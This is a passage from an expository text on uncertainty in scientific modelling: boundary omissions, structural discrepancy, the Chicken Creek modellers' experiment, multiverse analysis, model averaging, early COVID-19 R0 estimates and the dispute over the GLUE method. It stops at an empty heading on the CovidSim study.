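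Someone must also choose the model's purpose. Oreskes and colleagues pointed out that when "adequate" means compliance with a regulation, the regulation may be inadequate. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, accept that values enter through the goals people use to assess a model, and think that assessment should allow for those values.

### Finding what the boundary left out

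Boundary errors are the easiest to miss because the usual calculations of uncertainty cannot detect them. Suppose a modeller is unsure whether each case infects 0.7 or 0.9 others and runs the closed model, which leaves out arrivals from outside, with both values. Starting from 50 cases, it gives between 0 and 6 cases after twenty generations. With 10 arrivals per generation, the same two values give 33 and 94 cases. The two ranges do not overlap, and the closed model's output contains no sign of the problem. Leaving out arrivals is equivalent to being certain that there are none. Because the equations have no term for arrivals, the modeller cannot vary them, and uncertainty about them never widens the reported range. This is one reason to list a model's omissions beside the range.

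Modellers can look for omissions by widening the boundary. The National Research Council suggests including a fuller representation and seeing whether the answer changes much. A rough version may be enough. In the example, each arrival per generation adds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases to the steady level. If the local hospital can cope with 25 cases, five arrivals per generation are enough to fill it, and the modeller can ask whether five is plausible before collecting any travel data. If the factor turns out to be unimportant, the modeller can remove it, since every addition brings more uncertain parameters. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2023) gives the example of a model of a polluted aquifer that grows to include crops and then human health.

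Other checks use information from outside the model. Doctors could ask patients where they caught the disease, and if a fifth of them say they caught it abroad, the closed model is wrong. In the spirit of Sterman, the modeller can also ask of each outside input whether the system inside the boundary might change that input.

People affected by a decision may know of effects that the modellers have not considered. Parents, for example, know who will look after their children when a school closes. Silva and colleagues recommend consulting them on both the assumptions and the options to compare. Consultation cannot reveal a factor that nobody has noticed. It also takes time and trust, so Silva and colleagues want modellers to build relationships with the people affected before an epidemic starts.

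## Uncertainty from the choice of equations and from modellers' decisions

Once modellers have decided what to include, they must choose equations to connect the quantities, and two sets of equations can fit the same data but give different estimates of important quantities. Suppose that cases of a new disease grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling every three and a half days, and that people are infectious for ten days on average (γ = 0.1). In the SIR model the early growth rate is β − γ, so β is 0.3 and R0 is 3. The SEIR model adds a delay before people can pass the disease on. If that delay averages five days, the same growth rate requires an R0 of (1 + 0.2 × 5)(1 + 0.2 × 10) = 6, because each case must infect more people to make up for the delay.

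Under the SIR model, the epidemic will stop growing once 67 percent of people are immune, compared with 83 percent under the SEIR model. Early case counts cannot show which model is right, since both produce the same curve. This uncertainty about which equations represent the target system well enough is called structural uncertainty. Parametric uncertainty concerns only the numbers in the equations, assuming that the equations are right. An epidemiologist who used the SIR model and put a careful range around R0 might report 2.7 to 3.3, and a reader would not learn that the SEIR model gives an R0 of 6.

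### Model discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave structural error a place of its own in the mathematics. In its simplest form, their idea is:

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error

or, in the symbols of O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*,

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions of the observation, θ (theta) for the parameters, η (eta) for the model, δ (delta) for the discrepancy and ε (epsilon) for the measurement error. Modellers who calibrate in the usual way leave out δ, and so assume the model would be perfect with the right parameters.

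Discrepancy acts like bias in a set of measurements, except that its size and even its direction can change with conditions. In a chaotic system, a small discrepancy can grow until the forecast is useless.

Structural uncertainty is harder to calculate than uncertainty about inputs. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) explains that a modeller can put a probability distribution on the inputs and run the model many times to see how far the output varies. The modeller has to assess the difference between the output and the real world separately.

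### A machine without friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied what happens when a modeller ignores discrepancy. They invented a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. Without friction it would produce y = 0.65x. Because of friction and similar losses, it actually produces

y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The losses are about 5 percent of the ideal output at an effort of 1 and a sixth of it at an effort of 4. The modeller does not know this formula and uses a model without friction, y = βx. The parameter β is a physical quantity, the rate at which the machine converts effort into work when the effort is very small, and its true value is 0.65.

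O'Hagan reports the results of fitting the straight line to noisy observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4. The last column below gives the error divided by the stated standard deviation.

| Number of observations | Estimate of β | Stated standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

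With 91 observations, the modeller would report a 95 percent range of roughly 0.55 to 0.59, which excludes the true value by a wide margin. A straight line can account for the lost work only through a lower slope. More observations determine the best-fitting slope, 0.565, more exactly but don't bring it closer to the true value. The stated standard deviation measures how well the modeller knows that best-fitting slope, and it shrinks as observations are added even if a straight line is the wrong shape.

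One sign that a model's equations may be wrong is that a fitted parameter changes with the range of data used. With unlimited observations, efforts between 0.1 and 2 give a slope of 0.605, whereas efforts between 2 and 6 give 0.529. A physical constant should not vary in this way. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) likewise notes that calibrating a wrong model to different data sets can produce incompatible parameter values. Another sign is a pattern in the errors that remain after fitting. With a slope of 0.565, the machine does more work than the model predicts at efforts below 3 and less at efforts above 3. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when such a smooth pattern appears. But O'Hagan warns that even in this tiny model it takes a lot of data to see the curve.

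How much the error matters depends on what the modeller wants from the model. At an effort of 2, the fitted line is about 4 percent too low. Outside the range of the data, it is 13 percent too high at an effort of 6 and 39 percent too high at 12. A second example of O'Hagan's is closer to forecasting an epidemic's peak. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools, and the model gets the shape of the cooling slightly wrong. Calibrated to 91 observations from the early warming, the model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The true peak is 12.2 and comes in less than half the predicted time.

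Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine partly helps. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented δ as an unknown smooth curve, equally likely to lie above or below zero. With this term, the range for β is much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, although it still misses 0.65. Predictions at efforts within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations, but predictions far outside that range do not improve, because there are no observations there to constrain the curve.

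The parameter β is still not identifiable without further information, because the data determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work. That could be 1.30 from a β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12, or 1.00 from a β of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.18. For any β, there is a discrepancy curve that makes up the difference exactly.

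An engineer knows something about the discrepancy. Friction has no effect at zero effort, and otherwise it always reduces the work. When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to start at zero and then fall, they recovered the true value of the parameter. They conclude that only realistic assumptions about the discrepancy will do this. Later critics have objected that the method depends on such assumptions. But *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) finds that every approach to calibration needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy to estimate the parameters accurately.

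The machine is a toy example whose inventors knew the answer, so it cannot show how large such errors are in practice. It does show that a narrow range is not evidence of a sound structure, and that to do better a modeller needs to know what the equations leave out. The engineer at least knew the direction of the error, which an epidemiologist often will not.

### Fifty equations for one quantity

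In hydrology, modellers can choose between many published equations for the same process. To estimate how much water farmers withdraw to irrigate wheat, a modeller first calculates the evapotranspiration (the water that evaporates from the soil and that plants give off) of a reference crop such as grass, then converts this to a figure for wheat, and finally to the amount of water withdrawn. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, count about 50 equations for the first step, and hydrologists do not agree on which is best. Two of the most common, Priestley-Taylor and Penman-Monteith, can give results that differ by a factor of 2 or more.

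Most modellers pick one equation and vary only the numbers in it. Puy and colleagues instead treated the choice of equation as an uncertain input. They added a switch that picked one of the two equations at random in each run, alongside random values for the other inputs. The estimates of water withdrawal then varied much more than with either equation alone. A modeller who used only one equation would not have seen this disagreement between the equations, which the switch carried through all three steps.

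Even this wider spread understates the uncertainty about the equations if none of those in the switch is right for these fields. The spread can also be too wide, because a random switch does not reflect anyone's judgement about which equation is best. A hydrologist with measurements from a similar climate might have good reason to favour one equation, and the spread should then be narrower.

### The Chicken Creek experiment

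Hydrologists have also tested how far modellers' own decisions affect a prediction. Chicken Creek is an artificial catchment, an area of land that drains to one point, in a mining district of north-eastern Germany. Its builders laid two to four metres of sand over compacted clay and left the surface bare. The 6-hectare slope drains into a small lake. *Comparative predictions of discharge from an artificial catchment (Chicken Creek)* (Holländer, Blume and colleagues, 2009) describes the first round of an experiment in which ten modellers predicted how much water would leave the catchment. The organisers withheld the discharge records from them.

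The modellers received the heights of the surface and of the clay, the texture and depth of the soil, hourly weather records, the extent of the vegetation and an aerial photograph. This was more than most hydrologists have for a stream without a gauge, and the modellers thought the task looked straightforward. Each chose a model, usually a familiar one that was at hand. They had no budget for the work and little time.

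The modellers' predictions of evapotranspiration ranged from 88 to 579 mm a year, and those of discharge from 19 to 346 mm. No simulation came close to the measured water balance over the full three years. Holländer and colleagues name the modellers' personal judgement as a major source of the differences. For example, the modellers all used the same texture data to estimate how fast water passes through the soil, but they applied different published formulas and databases, and their estimates ranged from 50 to 420 mm an hour.

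The modellers also shared mistakes that a comparison of their models could not have exposed. Nine of the ten overestimated evapotranspiration. Most of them assumed that the water went underground, whereas much of it ran off the surface. None of them used the aerial photograph, which showed the gullies that this runoff had cut. They also missed that newly laid sand starts out dry. All their experience was of natural catchments, and four of them ran their models until the water levels settled, then started the prediction from there.

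Before the second round the modellers presented their results to one another and visited the site, most of them in December 2008. They saw how deep the gullies were and learned that a crust on the sand kept rain from soaking in. They received no new data. *Impact of modellers' decisions on hydrological a priori predictions* (Holländer, Bormann and colleagues, 2014) reports that the standard deviation of the predicted evapotranspiration fell by 33 to 52 percent. One modeller switched to a different model because the first could not represent what they had all seen at the site.

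The modellers agreed that there was a crust but represented it differently. Their values for the rate at which water passes through it ranged from 0.06 to 20 mm an hour, a factor of more than 300. Their predictions of the highest daily discharge in the second year ranged from 24 to 1,433 cubic metres, while the measured peak was 897. The average prediction of evapotranspiration also rose by 56 mm a year, although nearly all of them had already overestimated it. Their predictions of evapotranspiration had probably converged while becoming less accurate.

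They did better on total discharge. The measured figure for the second year works out at about 105 mm, and four of the nine modellers with complete results came within 6 percent of it. But two of those four disagreed about where the rest of the 565 mm of rain had gone. One calculated that 374 mm evaporated and 88 mm stayed in the ground, and the other calculated 452 mm and 20 mm, so at least one of them came close on discharge while being wrong about the rest of the water.

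For the third round, the organisers offered extra measurements at notional prices. Seven modellers took part, and each chose data worth between 1,160 and 32,540 euros. Those who spent more did not improve more. Among the six who gave complete results for the second year in both rounds, the range for evapotranspiration widened from 266–465 mm to 248–528 mm. Three of the four modellers who had come so close on discharge were still taking part, and with the new data their predictions were between 39 and 83 percent too high.

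Holländer and colleagues conclude that a modeller's understanding of the system matters as much as the model, and that the visit and the discussions helped more than the extra data. They rated the predictions for the third year on a scale from 0 to 3, giving a 1 in the first round, a 3 in the second and a 2 in the last. These ratings support their conclusion, but they also depend on whether the modellers included the right processes. The first-round predictions for that year had the smallest typical daily error of the three rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the visit improved the modellers' understanding than that it improved their forecasts.

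The test was also small, and its organisers call it qualitative. Modellers and models varied together, so nobody can say how much of the spread came from each. Nor can anyone separate the effect of the visit from that of the workshop that came with it. The site was eroding, crusting over and growing plants while the modellers tried to predict its behaviour, and none of them had worked on an artificial catchment or in that climate, so predictions for an ordinary valley would probably have differed less.

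### Many analysts with the same data

A later contest removed one of these difficulties by giving everyone the same model, HBV. In *Impact of Hydrological Modellers' Decisions and Attitude* (2018), 17 hydrologists calibrated it to a river on the Greek island of Lesbos. They had identical data and code, and this time they could see the discharge record. They adjusted the parameters by hand for one working day without consulting one another.

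The organisers scored each result by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than the average of the observations. Eight of the 17 results reached 0.5, the threshold for a satisfactory fit. The best scored 0.56 and the worst −45.9. Of the modellers who first worked out which parameters mattered most, 86 percent reached 0.5, compared with 20 percent of those who used trial and error.

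So the spread at Chicken Creek need not have come only from the differences between models. But the contest was held at a summer school, and four of the contestants had never modelled a catchment before. Much of their spread reflects inexperience and haste, which training could reduce. All 17 contestants' simulations had the river dry for 40 to 80 percent of the year, while the gauge recorded at least a trickle throughout. Since they all used the same model and failed in the same way, its equations are a plausible cause.

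Many-analyst studies test whether professionals also differ by having separate teams of researchers answer one question with the same data. In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould and colleagues gave two ecological data sets to 174 teams. Some teams estimated how the number of siblings in a nest affects the growth of young blue tits. On average, more siblings meant less growth, but the estimates ranged from strong negative effects to almost none, and a few were positive and statistically significant. Other teams estimated how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant, some positive and some negative.

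Other researchers rated the quality of each analysis, and their ratings were not strongly related to how far a result lay from the average, so carelessness does not easily explain the differences. The teams had chosen different variables and statistical models, and a reader who saw only one of their papers would not have learned about the alternatives. These choices mattered less for the blue tits, where most teams agreed on the direction of the effect, than for the eucalyptus, where they did not.

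### Running every defensible combination

A many-analyst study records the choices that people happen to make, and it needs a lot of people. In a multiverse analysis, one team tries to cover the choices systematically. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team lists every decision it could have made differently, finds legitimate alternatives for each, discards combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis for every combination that remains.

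Linde and colleagues applied this to a study of why news outlets in some countries write more about China than those in others. The original study had found more coverage in countries that trade more with China. They varied six decisions, including which words mark an article as being about China, how many articles an outlet must have published to count, and which statistical model to use. That gave 144 combinations. Every central estimate was positive, as in the original, so the direction of the effect did not depend on one particular combination, though some of the 95 percent intervals included zero.

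The method can also help when published studies conflict. One group of researchers had found that small teams of scientists produce more disruptive work than large teams, meaning work that later authors cite without citing its predecessors. Another group found the opposite. The two had used different databases, different periods for counting citations and different control variables, so a reader could not tell which difference was responsible. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, measured the spread of the estimates b₁ to b_K from K models around their average b̄:

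variance between models = (1/K) × Σ(b_k − b̄)²

Leibel and Bornmann also calculated how much each decision changes the result. Across the models they considered plausible, larger teams did produce less disruptive work, but the effect was so small that they doubt it has any practical importance. This finding is more useful to a science ministry than either of the original headlines.

The weak point is the list of combinations. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran a very large number of them on questions in political science and found that the results varied widely. Auspurg (2025) objected that including inferior combinations exaggerates the spread. For example, suppose that four sound analyses give effects of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Now suppose that leaving out an important control variable, an error that a competent analyst would not make, lowers each estimate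 by 0.30. Including both options gives eight estimates, half of them negative, and a standard deviation of 0.15, almost seven times as large.

When modellers combine every option for every decision, most of the combinations can include at least one poor choice. Ten decisions, each with one good option and one poor one, give 1,024 combinations, and only one of them has no poor choices. The proportion of combinations that give a positive result is therefore not the probability that the effect is positive, and modellers can change that proportion by adding or removing a few options.

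But researchers often disagree about which options are inferior. In the dispute over team size, one side believed that the other had left out an essential control. If researchers running a multiverse analysis may discard any option they consider poor, they can also discard inconvenient results. Linde and colleagues accept that choosing the combinations gives researchers another kind of freedom, and recommend fixing a small set of important ones in advance. Auspurg's objection is strongest where there are established reasons to reject an option, such as when it omits a control variable that everyone knows affects both cause and outcome. Without such reasons, the spread of results is real structural uncertainty.

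### Averaging over models

A forecaster with several plausible models may need a single probability. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), the statistician David Draper argued against choosing one model and then proceeding as if it were certainly right. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster keeps all the models and weights each by its probability in light of the data:

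P(outcome | data) = Σ P(outcome | model k, data) × P(model k | data)

The vertical bar means "given". The weight P(model k | data) is proportional to the probability of model k before the data are considered, multiplied by the probability of the data under model k. The weights add up to 1.

In the epidemic example, suppose that a health ministry can immunise 75 percent of the population. After allowing for uncertainty about parameters, the SIR model gives a 90 percent probability that this will stop the epidemic, and the SEIR model gives 10 percent. The epidemiologist at first considers the models equally likely. Case counts do not favour either model, but records of how long patients took to infect others are three times as probable under the SIR model. The SIR model therefore gets a weight of 0.75 and the SEIR model 0.25, and the average probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1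 = 0.70. This average includes both the uncertainty within each model and the disagreement between them. A minister should still be told about the disagreement, because the average alone does not show that one model gives only a 10 percent chance of success.

The weights can greatly overstate how certain we should be about a model. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, examined nine versions of a model of the economy that central banks widely use as a starting point. On the original data, one version had a probability of 0.99. They then made 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35 percent of these, some version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions held that position across the data sets. Oelrich and colleagues show mathematically that such overconfidence is likely when the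 models are very different from one another, when they are flexible in different ways, or when they understate how much the data vary. A short list of contrasting models, such as a careful forecaster might draw up, is especially prone to it.

Because the weights must add up to 1, any model not on the list has a probability of zero. As data accumulate, the weight moves to whichever listed model comes closest to the process that produced the data, even if the match is poor. Suppose the list for the simple machine contains only two straight lines, one through the origin and one that may start elsewhere. With enough observations, nearly all the weight will go to the better line, and the averaged prediction will not account for the curve that friction causes.

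Simple averages have the same limit. The mean of the Chicken Creek predictions, 24.2 cubic metres of water a day, was close to the measured mean of 21.8 because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The combined prediction was too high when the stream was low and far too low after heavy rain, when it was as little as two-fifths of the measured flow. In the first round, nearly all the models got surface runoff wrong, and no weighting of them could have corrected that. The modellers had to visit the site to learn about the crust.

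## Uncertainty from parameter selection

Even correct equations can't produce a forecast until their parameters have values. The SIR model needs two parameters, β and γ, whereas Imperial College's CovidSim has 940 inputs. Modellers can measure a value directly, take it from earlier publications, ask experts, or calibrate the model by adjusting the value until the output matches observed data. A large model usually needs several of these methods.

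### Four sources of parameter values

Even direct measurements can be unreliable in a new epidemic, because the samples are small and the important events are hard to observe. *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Allen, Parry and Glass, 2021) collected estimates published in journals by the end of April 2020. For the average incubation period, the time from infection to the first symptoms, the estimates ranged from 1.8 to 9.9 days. The longest came from a handful of cases in Vietnam. The shortest came from a study of people who had travelled to Hubei, the Chinese province where the epidemic began, and assumed that each was infected on the last day of the trip. Many of the travellers had probably caught the virus earlier, so the figure is almost certainly too low. The same study gave 7.2 days for patients who had not travelled.

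The quantity people measure may also differ from the parameter in the model. Epidemic models need the generation interval, which is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Doctors rarely know when an infection happened, so they record the serial interval, the time between the two patients' first symptoms. Some COVID-19 patients fell ill before the person who infected them, so their serial intervals were negative, which is impossible for a generation interval. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) gives an example from hydrology, where a sample measures soil moisture at one point but a river model may use an average over several metres.

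Modellers who take a value from the literature also take on its weaknesses. In January 2020, researchers in Wuhan estimated an average serial interval of 7.5 days from six pairs of patients, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 19 days. Allen and colleagues found ten studies from March and April that assumed this value, although by early March newer estimates were averaging four to five days. Other modellers used the value for SARS, a related disease, which was 8.4 days. One team calculated a reproduction number for Spain of 6.5 with a serial interval of 7.5 days and 2.9 with an interval of 4.7 days. For Ecuador, the same two intervals gave 12.9 and 4.0.

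Experts can supply a value when there is nothing to measure yet. In CovidSim, the default increase in household contact after schools and universities closed was 50 percent. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, later tried values from 20 to 80 percent. Experts considered that range plausible, but the team acknowledged that they had chosen its width themselves and could equally well have made it narrower. Narrowing such a range makes the reported forecast more precise, even when the modeller has no new evidence.

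Calibration uses data about the whole system, such as daily deaths, to estimate values that nobody can observe separately. But several combinations of values may match the data equally well, and some may match for the wrong reasons.

### Published estimates of R0 in early 2020

By 1 February 2020, 11 studies had estimated R0 for the new coronavirus. Some were preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The preprint estimates averaged 3.61, with a 95 percent range of 2.77 to 4.45, while the peer-reviewed estimates averaged 2.54, with a range of 2.17 to 2.91.

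Two very high preprint estimates caused much of the difference, and without them the preprint average falls to 3.02. Two studies appeared both as preprints and in journals. One team lowered its estimate in the journal version, and the other left it unchanged. There are too few studies to tell whether the reviewed estimates were closer to the truth. Online searches for R0 peaked on 27 January, two days before the first reviewed estimate appeared.

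Most of the early estimates relied on case reports from China, particularly from Wuhan, so a fault in those reports would have shifted many of the estimates together. A hurried user who averaged the preprints and dropped the outliers might therefore have discarded the estimate from the only team that allowed for the fault.

Later estimates still varied widely. Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19*, combined 81 studies from the first ten months and calculated an average R0 of 2.66, with a 95 percent range of 2.41 to 2.94. That range applies only to the average, and the individual estimates ran from 0.4 to 12.58. Given that spread, about 95 percent of further studies should give values between 0.9 and 8. Part of the spread is real, because R0 depends on how people live and meet, but Dhungel and colleagues also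 found widely different estimates within single countries.

Politicians could find support for very different policies in the published estimates of R0. In March 2020 a senior British adviser said on television that the epidemic would stop once about 60 percent of people were immune. That figure corresponds to an R0 of 2.5, since 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. Dhungel and colleagues found that only 31 percent of the estimates published by then were that low. They recommend that officials stop using R0 as a policy tool and rely on quantities they can calculate more exactly, such as hospital use, deaths and doubling times.

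### Why a good fit does not settle the parameters

Case counts show the doubling time directly, but R0 has to be worked out with a model. Early in an SIR epidemic, the growth rate is β − γ. If it is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.4 and γ 0.2, or β could be 0.3 and γ 0.1. Both pairs fit the early counts perfectly, but they have different consequences:

| | β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 | β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
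| Average length of infection | 5 days | 10 days |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R0 | 2 | 3 |
| Share who must be immune to stop the spread | 50% | 67% |
| Share eventually infected | about 80% | about 94% |
| Early growth rate if people cut contacts by 60% | −0.04 | +0.02 |

The share eventually infected, z, solves z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z) if the outbreak starts from a few cases and nobody is immune. The last row matters most to a government considering a lockdown, because the same cut in contacts ends the epidemic with the first pair of values but only slows it with the second.

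A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine its value. Early case counts identify the difference β − γ, but neither β nor γ separately, even if the model's equations are exactly right. In O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction, by contrast, the parameter was not identifiable because the modeller's equation was wrong.

A longer record of cases helps only slowly to tell the two pairs of parameter values apart. When a tenth of the population has caught the disease, the infected group grows at 0.16 per day with the first pair and 0.17 with the second, and ordinary noise in the case counts could easily hide the difference. Data on how long infections last are more useful. If doctors find that infections last ten days on average, γ is 0.1 and R0 is 3. If they can say only that the average is between 8 and 12 days, R0 lies between 2.6 and 3.4.

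Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, used this kind of reasoning to compare seven studies that appeared online between 23 and 26 January 2020. All seven teams assumed that cases were growing exponentially, so their estimates of R0 depended on the growth rate r, the average generation interval G, and the variation between generation intervals. Park and colleagues measure this variation by κ (kappa), the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the average. If generation intervals follow a gamma distribution, a common curve for waiting times, then:

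R0 = (1 + κrG)^(1/κ)

In the SIR model κ is 1, so the formula becomes 1 + rG. With r at 0.2, R0 is 2 when G is five days and 3 when G is ten days, as in the table.

Across the seven studies, the central estimates were 0.17 per day for r and about 8.5 days for G. With these values, R0 is 2.4 if κ is 1, 3.0 if κ is 0.5, and close to 4.2 if all generation intervals are nearly the same length. Each team had fixed κ, so none of the published ranges allowed for uncertainty in it. When Park and colleagues included the uncertainty in all three quantities, they got an R0 of 3.0 with a 95 percent range of 2.1 to 4.6. The share of people who must be immune is then between 52 and 78 percent.

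The range for R0, from 2.1 to 4.6, was wider than those of six of the seven studies. One team had first reported an R0 of 3.8, with a range of 3.6 to 4.0. Within a week it lowered its estimate to 3.11, well below that range. Even the wider range of 2.1 to 4.6 may be too narrow, because the calculation treated the studies as independent although they used overlapping data.

In January 2020 the growth rate, r, was the largest source of uncertainty. When Park and colleagues narrowed its range to a quarter of the width, as if more data had come in, the generation interval, G, mattered more. Further case counts reduce the uncertainty in r but not in G or κ, which health workers have to estimate by tracing who infected whom, and when. Doubling times are therefore a good guide to next week's cases, as Dhungel and colleagues suggest, but a ministry still has to estimate R0 to know how many people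 to immunise.

### Equifinality

In the SIR model, one extra measurement is enough to separate the two parameters. A river model may have a dozen or more parameters, and hydrologists often calibrate all of them to a single record of flow. Many parameter sets, and even many different sets of equations, then fit the data acceptably well, which Beven calls equifinality. The word came from the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can produce similar landscapes. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) suggests that equifinality may be unavoidable in detailed models of complex environmental systems.

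Beven wants modellers to keep every parameter set they cannot reject and to forecast with all of them. Many modellers instead search harder for the best set. Beven objects that good sets are commonly scattered across the whole range of possible values, and that the best one usually changes when the modeller calibrates to a different period.

A demanding test can eliminate almost every set of parameter values. In a 1968 study, the geophysicist Frank Press generated five million models of the Earth's interior by drawing random values for the properties of rock at 23 depths. He compared each model with the Earth's mass, the travel times of earthquake waves and 97 of the periods at which the planet vibrates. Six models passed every test, and Press rejected three of those as physically implausible. The standard model of the time failed. If Press had stopped at the first model that passed, he would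 not have known that others could pass too.

Press had many kinds of data that constrained the same few properties. Hydrologists have tried to do the same by measuring at more places within a catchment, but Beven reports disappointing results. A measurement at one place often requires a parameter value that applies only there, so collecting more data also adds unknown parameters.

### The GLUE method and the dispute about it

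In *The future of distributed models*, Beven and Binley (1992) proposed generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), a five-step method for working with many parameter sets at once.

1. The modeller chooses a plausible range for each parameter.
2. A computer draws a large number of parameter sets at random from these ranges and runs the model with each one.
3. The modeller scores each run by how well it matches the observations, and rejects every set whose score is too low.
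4. The modeller gives the remaining sets weights in proportion to their scores, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. The computer runs all the remaining sets under the conditions of the forecast. The modeller reports a range from the weighted results, for instance by leaving out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

Suppose an epidemiologist observes a growth rate of 0.20 per day and accepts any modelled rate between 0.18 and 0.22. The score is 1 for an exact match and falls in a straight line to 0 at either limit. Four random draws might turn out like this:

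| β | γ | Growth rate | Score | Weight | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | rejected | – |

The weighted average of R0 is 2.5. The epidemiologist should report the range from 2 to 3 as well, because the case counts give no reason to prefer either end.

Statisticians object that GLUE lets the modeller choose any reasonable score. The likelihood used in statistics is the probability of the observed data if a given parameter set is right, and calculating it requires an explicit description of the errors. If the epidemiologist squared the scores, the weight of the third set would fall from 0.2 to 0.11, and probability theory gives no reason to prefer either version. A 90 percent range from GLUE therefore need not have a 90 percent chance of containing the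 true value.

In 2006 Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini went further and called the method incoherent, because it does not learn from data as the rules of probability require. The simplest formal likelihood, for T independent errors that follow a normal distribution, is:

likelihood ∝ (error variance)^(−T/2)

Two parameter sets for a river model might have Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.80 and 0.79, which means that their error variances are 20 and 21 percent of the variance of the observed flow. With 100 days of data, the likelihood formula for independent, normally distributed errors gives the first set about 11 times the weight of the second. With 1,000 days, it gives the first set about 40 billion times the weight. A user of generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) who takes the efficiencies as weights gives the sets 0.80 and 0.79, however long the record is.

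The critics argue that a method that draws no more from 1,000 days than from 100 wastes data. Beven considers the formal answer the unreasonable one, because the formula almost eliminates a parameter set that fits nearly as well as the best. Odds of 40 billion to 1 are right only if the equations are correct and each day's error is independent of the previous day's. For real rivers, a model that is too low today will probably be too low tomorrow, and the size and direction of its errors change between dry and wet periods.

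In *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) replied directly to Mantovan and Todini. They showed that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE for modellers who are prepared to make very strong assumptions about the errors. Under those assumptions, GLUE can be coherent too. In *GLUE*, looking back after twenty years, Beven and Binley (2014) described the controversy as ongoing.

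The reply is a good answer to the claim that formal likelihoods are always better, since a precise calculation from false assumptions can make a modeller far too confident. But it does not justify reading an informal range as a probability. Beven accepts that the true probability of an observation may be hard to estimate except in ideal cases. A modeller can hold back part of the record and count how often those observations fall within the GLUE range. That check is useful only for forecasts under similar conditions, because GLUE also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

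### How calibration can hide an error in the equations

Calibration can shift a parameter in an epidemic model, just as it lowered the machine's slope to make up for the missing friction. Suppose infections grow at 0.20 per day while testing expands, and the share of infections that tests detect grows at 0.05 per day, doubling every two weeks. Reported cases then grow at 0.25 per day. An epidemiologist who knows that γ is 0.1 but whose model has no term for testing will calibrate β to 0.35 instead of 0.30, and will report an R0 of 3.5 instead of 3. The model will match past cases perfectly, but if testing stops expanding, reported cases four weeks later will be about a quarter of the forecast.

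Something similar may have happened in January 2020. One of the seven studies that Park and colleagues compared estimated an R0 of 5.47 on the assumption that the share of cases being reported had stayed the same. The estimate fell to 3.30 on the assumption that reporting had doubled after China issued guidelines for diagnosis.

Beven describes how the same thing can happen with rainfall. After a long dry spell, river models commonly predict too little flow when the rain returns. If the modeller lets the calibration adjust the rainfall record, it will add rain to the first storms. The modelled soil may then hold too much water, so the calibration will remove rain from later storms. With the adjusted record, the model may match the river's flow well without the record being any closer to the rain that fell.

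As a safeguard, Beven proposes that modellers decide before running the model how far its output may lie from each observation, allowing for measurement errors and for differences between the measured and modelled quantities. They should then reject every parameter set that breaks these limits, even if none is left. In one hydrological study, every set failed 10 of 13 such tests. In a study of algae in the Dutch lake Veluwe, the modellers had to widen their limits by half before any run of their simplest model passed. Such failures show that the equations or the data are faulty, which modellers might have missed if they had only searched for the best-fitting set.

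### The CovidSim study

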